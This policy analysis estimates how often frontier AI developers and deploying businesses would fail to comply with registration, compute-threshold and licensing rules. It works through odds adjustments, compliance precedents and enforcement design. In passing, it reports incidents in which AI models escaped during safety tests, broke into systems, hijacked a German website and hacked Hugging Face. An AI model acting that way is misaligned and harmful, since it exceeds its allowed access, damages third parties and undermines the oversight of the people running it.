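Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. OpenAI built eight, Google six, Anthropic five, and Meta and xAI two each. These five established developers account for 70% of the list. Seven other companies built the remaining ten: Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance, Inflection, Aramco and the Chinese laboratory now called Z.AI.

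Another 22 models might exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had to infer the computation behind many models from their test scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 could therefore easily be below the European threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26. If the total is growing steadily from Epoch AI's 33–55 towards that range, about 55 to 115 models are above 10^25 today.

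Fewer models are above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. The true number is probably between 10 and 20. The projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 fell short of the roughly 10^27 operations needed to continue OpenAI's pattern of ever larger runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below 10^26. However, Epoch AI counts all models built from one base as a single model and can't count unreleased ones, while SB 53 requires a report for each substantially modified version.

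The followers are a more loosely defined group of about 20 companies that have crossed a threshold or could do so in the next few years. They include the seven companies on Epoch AI's list, the other five Chinese developers that American agencies accused of distillation, and firms such as South Korea's Naver.

Thousands of others modify open models, but very few of them come near a threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing frontier models for countries that want AI under their own control, reports a total of 4.6 × 10^23 operations by the EU's method, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23.

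The last group consists of businesses that offer AI services without training frontier models. China's registers listed about 2,200 such services and apps in October 2026. The American and European frontier rules don't require such businesses to register, so nobody has a comparable count for the US or Europe.

### Turning a past case into a range

The calculation uses odds instead of percentages, because doubling a 60% rate would give an impossible 120%. A rate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, meaning one violator for every three companies that comply. The steps are:

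1. Take the noncompliance rate from the closest past case and convert it to odds.
2. Double the odds for each factor that clearly encourages violations, and halve them for each that clearly discourages them. The factors are the number of regulated parties, how visible a violation is, how much the violator gains, and whether anyone besides the regulated party reports the facts.
3. Convert back: rate = odds ÷ (1 + odds).
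4. Give a range from half the resulting odds to twice them.

Doubling is a round number and may be too small for some factors. In the American tax figures, the misreporting rate is 6% for income that third parties report and 55% for income they don't, a 19-fold difference in the odds. But the two kinds of income differ in other ways, and nobody has tested outside reporting on AI developers, so a factor of two is a cautious choice.

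Each rate is the share of companies bound by a duty that break it in a given year. "Moderate" confidence means about a 70% chance that the true rate is inside the range, and "low" means about 50%.

### Registration

SB 53 has applied to the five established developers for 11 months and the EU's duties for 16, which comes to about 11 company-years. No regulator has publicly accused any of them of hiding a model. Zero violations in so small a sample doesn't mean a zero rate, so a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary year of compliance:

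(0 + 1) ÷ (11 + 2) ≈ 8%, or odds of 1 to 12

A company can hardly sell a frontier model to millions of people without the authorities noticing, and skipping a short form saves almost nothing. Halving the odds of noncompliance once for each of these reasons gives 1 to 48, or 2%, with a range of 1–4%.

Large developers' response to another disclosure law fits this estimate. California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish documents about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published them, but that some were vague.

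The best starting point for estimating the rate of false, late or incomplete filings is the accusation record under SB 53. A watchdog has accused one of the five developers, OpenAI, of breaking its own published framework, and the same correction gives a rate of (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 29%. A registration statement is much simpler than a safety framework, with only a few facts about the company, most of which rivals and journalists can check. Halving the odds twice gives 9%, with a range of 5–15%.

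For the followers, the closest case is the 2024 Seoul pledge, under which 8 of 20 companies (40%) hadn't published the safety framework they promised. A legal duty with fines should work better than a pledge, so this estimate halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 25%. A Chinese laboratory with no customers in Europe has little to fear from the European Commission, while a European company like Mistral can't ignore it, and these two effects roughly cancel out. The followers also have fewer compliance lawyers than Google, so their odds of a faulty filing are set at double those of the established developers, which gives 17%.

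Businesses that deploy models resemble users of personal computer software, 25% to 37% of which was unlicensed in counts of Windows 7 copies and of software generally. The estimate for unregistered businesses starts at 30% and stays there because two adjustments cancel out. There are thousands of these businesses and few inspectors, but Chinese apps must display their registration number, so a missing number is easy to spot. The quality of the businesses' filings is harder to estimate, since audits of privacy labels found discrepancies in 16% to 81% of apps. Starting from 50% and halving the odds, because a registration form is shorter than a privacy label, gives an estimate of 33% for filings with discrepancies.

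### Compute thresholds

Outsiders can't see the training computation that determines whether a company must report a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU's rules nor the American executive order of 2023 created an independent way to check the computation a developer reports or to detect training runs it left out. This doubles the estimated odds that an established developer conceals a covered model, from 1:48 to 1:24, or a probability of 4%. Visibility and self-declaration count as one factor because they describe the same problem.

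Established developers are far more likely to report badly than not to report. The 29% estimate from SB 53 needs no adjustment, since it comes from a threshold rule. It may even understate noncompliance, because developers seldom explain clearly what they have changed in their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% on a lenient test that accepts an account if it mentions the right class of commitment, even without saying what changed.

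Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies didn't identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. This would be consistent with companies preferring not to draw attention to bad news, but it doesn't prove intent. A Claude-family model did the first round of coding and only Zhu reviewed it, though repeat runs by the model mostly agreed. Few of these omissions are violations, because California requires developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks but not to itemise what changed.

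Amendments to SB 53 also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The recorded rate of false-filing violations will therefore be lower than the rate of inaccurate filings.

Followers are more likely than established developers to hide a large training run. Because developers declare their own computation, the estimate doubles followers' odds of doing so from 1 to 3 (25%) to 2 to 3 (40%). If about a third of the computing power in China consists of smuggled chips, an accurate total could also reveal that a Chinese developer uses them, which would make reporting riskier than not reporting. Nobody knows how many developers are in that position, so the estimate doesn't include another doubling, but 57% would also be reasonable.

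The largest gap in California's rule, by far, is that many models lawfully fall below its compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the share of models under the threshold is probably lower at other laboratories. A fair guess is that a third to two-thirds of leading models fall below it. Very little of that is avoidance, because nobody has shown that a developer shrank a model to escape the law. McCandlish also said Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, although that might affect Anthropic more than most.

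The reporting duties also have gaps that let companies leave some incidents unreported without counting as noncompliant. SB 53 requires incident reports only when an event kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test in which OpenAI's models escaped, according to KQED. Mission Local adds that the law didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and OpenAI did not disclose it.

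### Deployment licences

Outside China, the licensing estimates are for a rule that doesn't exist. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models encourages developers to give the government early access but expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to the CHRO Association. These companies include four of the five established developers, all but Meta.

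A company's willingness to take a voluntary test is weak evidence that it would comply with a binding one, because a company that volunteers can still release its model whenever it likes. If a product earns an extra $9.6 million a week, as in the earlier example of a $50 billion company, a six-month wait for a licence costs about $250 million in revenue. That delay doubles the odds of an unlicensed release by an established developer. But a public release can't be hidden, which halves the odds, so the estimate stays at 2%.

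Breaking the terms of a licence is much easier to hide. Uber, Facebook and Epic Games all evaded Apple's review of iPhone apps, so a company's size and reputation give little assurance that it will comply. The estimate again starts from 29%. The larger gain from cheating roughly cancels the benefit of having officials test the model instead of relying on the developer's report.

Estimated noncompliance among followers rises from its starting rate of 25% to 40% because a foreign laboratory can publish a model's weights from its own country, and the regulator can't recall them. Businesses that deploy models would face more delay under a licence than under simple registration, which doubles their odds of noncompliance and raises the estimate from 30% to 46%. They would probably comply with licence terms no better than app developers comply with privacy labels, so the estimate for licence terms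 stays at its starting rate of 50%.

| Control | Group | No filing or licence | False, late or incomplete; broken terms | Lawfully outside the rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Established developers | 1–4% | 5–15% | Almost none | Moderate |
| Registration | Followers | 15–40% | 10–30% | Most firms that modify models | Low |
| Registration | Deploying businesses | 20–45% | 20–50% | All outside China | Low |
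| Compute threshold | Established developers | 2–8% | 15–45% | A third to two-thirds of leading models at 10^26; few at 10^25 | Low |
| Compute threshold | Followers | 25–55% | 30–60% | Most models at 10^26 | Low |
| Compute threshold | Deploying businesses | No duty | No duty | All | High |
| Deployment licence | Established developers | 1–4% | 15–45% | Models used only inside the company | Low |
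| Deployment licence | Followers | 25–55% | 30–60% | Models with no users in the country | Low |
| Deployment licence | Deploying businesses | 30–65% | 35–65% | Private use within a business | Low |

If each of the five established developers has a 2% chance of failing to register each year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 10% in one year and about 40% over five. Companies watch each other, though, and if one gets away with a lenient reading of a rule, others may copy it.

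If 25% of the 20 followers did not comply, five would fail to register. Most of the companies missing from a register would therefore be followers, even though the most capable models are likely to come from the five established companies.

### The same violations on two bases

Suppose 20 developers exceed a threshold and two of them hide it. If those two hold 5% of the group's computing power, noncompliance is 10% by number of developers and 5% by computing power.

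The ranges in the table are shares of companies. For followers, they probably overstate the share of computation that goes unreported, because a company that trains one model just above the threshold counts as much as one that trains ten very large ones.

According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, so even a complete register of frontier developers would probably leave out most of it. Much of the rest runs ordinary services, but a regulator that counts only registered developers can't tell which part is used for something else.

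### How visible frontier training is

The main objection to using CB radio and pirated software as precedents is that frontier training is expensive and takes place in enormous buildings. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city cannot be hidden like a trucker's radio. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors, suppliers and power companies know about spending on that scale.

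This is a good reason to think a frontier developer can't hide its existence, which is why the estimates for unregistered established developers are so low. It is a much weaker reason to think a developer can't hide a training run. A run of 10^26 operations, at about $280 million, would cost less than 3% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. It would use about 32,000 H100s, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. From outside the data center, a covered run looks the same as other work on those chips.

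The chip record also shows that expensive, closely watched hardware can go missing. The alleged diversions alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for almost nine simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer check on the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. That gap of over $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons.

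Smugglers sell chips in batches to many buyers, but a training run needs tens of thousands in one place with fast connections between them. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence that a follower could get the chips than that it could train in secret for three months.

### Whether large licensed companies comply

Another objection is that CB users and app developers are the wrong comparison, because large licensed companies mostly obey their regulators. Phone companies are the best evidence for this. Pakistan's mobile operators blocked 26 million fake phones using lists from the regulator, and Nigeria's operators revalidated or blocked 9 million lines when a minister set a deadline. A company has strong reasons to carry out a clear order when it has thousands of employees and could lose its licence or have its offices raided.

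Some AI companies have even asked for more rules. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company may ask for rules because it believes in them or because it can afford them more easily than its rivals. Either motive makes the company less likely to ignore the rules openly.

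But most of the registration records Nigeria's operators had collected were invalid. The table therefore gives established developers a low rate for failing to file and a much higher one for filing badly.

Insiders can also break rules that their company says it follows, as a Super Micro co-founder allegedly did. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had begun an internal investigation and in May had disclosed a second subpoena from the US securities regulator. A large company's compliance depends on the insiders who have a reason to cheat, and in a frontier laboratory that could be a team trying to beat a rival's launch date.

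### Violations that nobody detected

Court cases and news reports are a biased sample of violations because investigators find some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose there are 10 large violators and 90 small ones, and investigators find 80% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. They would know about only 17 of the 100 violators, eight large and nine small, so large violators would seem to make up nearly half of the total instead of a tenth.

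Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on how investigators look for it. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, and it identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege a scheme worth more than 150 times the combined value of those purchases and shipments. Prosecutors tend to pursue large schemes with cooperative witnesses, while procurement notices reveal small purchases by public bodies, so both methods could miss a medium-sized private buyer.

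Most of the starting rates for followers and deploying businesses avoid this bias because they come from cases where somebody checked a whole group, such as the 20 companies in the Seoul pledge and the 10 million machines running Windows 7. The rates for established developers rely on public accusations, so they are subject to it. If watchdogs notice only half the breaches of SB 53, two of the five developers are in breach instead of one, and the corrected rate rises from 29% to 43%, close to the top of the range in the table. If they notice only a quarter, the range is too low.

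### Reports from the companies that supply the chips

Third-party reporting has the best record of reducing noncompliance, and the obvious third parties for AI are chip makers and cloud companies. The 2023 US executive order on AI included such a duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies had to report clusters that had very fast connections and exceeded 10^20 operations per second. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so they would not have had to report a cluster of 32,000 that performed 10^26 operations in three months. A reporting rule for cloud companies needs to count the chips that one customer uses over time as well as the speed of the cluster.

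Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required cloud companies to check their customers' identities, the Carnegie Endowment notes. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

Officials can use cloud records to rule out many customers without their cooperation, though the records can't show exactly how much computation a run used. Setting utilisation to 100% in the usual formula gives the most computation that a customer's chips could have performed. For H100s over 90 days, that maximum is below 10^26 operations if the customer had fewer than about 12,900 chips. Officials could ignore every customer under that number and question the few above it. The cut-off would need to be lower for chips that work faster with simpler number formats.

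A rough calculation gives the possible gain. Suppose cloud reports covered 60% of the followers and halved their odds of hiding a run twice, from 40% to 14%. The rate for the whole group would fall to:

0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 40% ≈ 25%

Cloud reports wouldn't cover Google, and the other established developers own or control much of the hardware they use, so the outside party for these companies would have to be an auditor. SB 53 doesn't require one, according to Mission Local. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and to let them report incidents and monitor key figures. If all five developers did this and the evaluators could speak freely to regulators, it would probably improve the accuracy of reports more than a larger fine would. Children's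 apps certified by outside organisations did no better than the rest, so the evaluators' independence matters a great deal, and companies shouldn't be able to choose whichever evaluator asks the fewest questions.

Employees are also a kind of outside check, but the amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Restoring that protection would cost little and would add people who could report a hidden run, since contractors build and maintain data centres and test models.

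### Making it safer to register than to hide

To avoid the FCC's mistake of fining only CB licence holders, a law has to make the penalty for hiding large enough to offset the lower chance of discovery. Suppose a registered developer that breaks a safety rule has a 50% chance of paying a $1 million fine, so its expected cost is $500,000. An unregistered developer has only a 10% chance of discovery, and if caught it pays the same $1 million plus a penalty H for hiding:

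0.1 × ($1 million + H) > $500,000, so H > $4 million

With a 2% chance of discovery, H would have to exceed $24 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which the legislature cut from $10 million, is well below either figure. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would accrue daily, so the cost of staying unregistered would grow over time.

Leniency towards late filers also encourages reporting. A developer that reports a forgotten training run before anyone asks should pay little or no penalty. Otherwise a company that discovers its own mistake has a reason to hide it. Governments could also promise not to use compute reports as evidence in chip-smuggling cases. That would probably persuade some foreign developers to report, but it would weaken the export controls, and Congress would be unlikely to agree.

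The simplest improvement to the published frameworks is a duty to list every change, as Zhu recommends. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main safety policy. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes.

### Tests that a developer can't prepare for

A licence depends on tests, and officials had to randomise the signals in the Wi-Fi radar tests because most prototypes recognised only the published ones. AI examiners would likewise need to change their questions between applications and test models anonymously after release.

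Approval would also need to cover training after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A licence for the pretrained model alone would not have covered that improvement.

Cloud platforms and app stores could refuse to carry models without a licence. This would reduce noncompliance most among businesses that deploy models, because there are thousands of them and only a few large platforms. It would do little to control models whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers.

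Faster reviews would also reduce the incentive to skip them. A two-week review would cost the company in the earlier example about $19 million in revenue instead of $250 million. Officials could probably review a model that quickly only if it were similar to ones they had already tested.

### Costs and activity abroad

Outside reporting makes cloud companies collect information that their customers would rather keep private. Laboratories treat training computation as a commercial secret, and McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively. Confidential reports to an agency would reduce that harm, but a government database of every large training run would be a target for spies.

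Fixed costs burden small companies most, as David Sacks argued about the proposed 10^25 threshold. If audits and reports cost $2 million a year, they would be a negligible expense for a developer that spends $10 billion a quarter but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $10 million a year. Combining a low compute threshold with a minimum company size, as Anthropic proposes, would solve most of this problem, but it would miss small companies that modify powerful models.

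Strict rules can also push developers abroad, so the noncompliance rate can understate the problem. Suppose 5 of 20 followers fail to register, a noncompliance rate of 25%. If three of the five leave the market and train and release their models elsewhere, the rate falls to 2 in 17, or 12%, even though anyone can still download those three companies' models.

A government's power over developers outside its borders depends on what they need from it. A developer that needs American chips or European customers has a reason to comply wherever its offices are. That leverage is weakening as models need less computation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. backslashN made a related point about proposed international agreements, some of which would rely on monitoring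 the largest computing clusters. If leading models already take less than 10^26 operations, a laboratory with a smaller, unmonitored cluster isn't far behind.

The size of this effect is the least certain estimate. No country has yet required a licence that delays frontier models for months, so there is no direct evidence of how many developers would leave. California's experience so far is mildly reassuring, since the leading American developers have remained subject to SB 53, but the law's duties are light and its fines are small.
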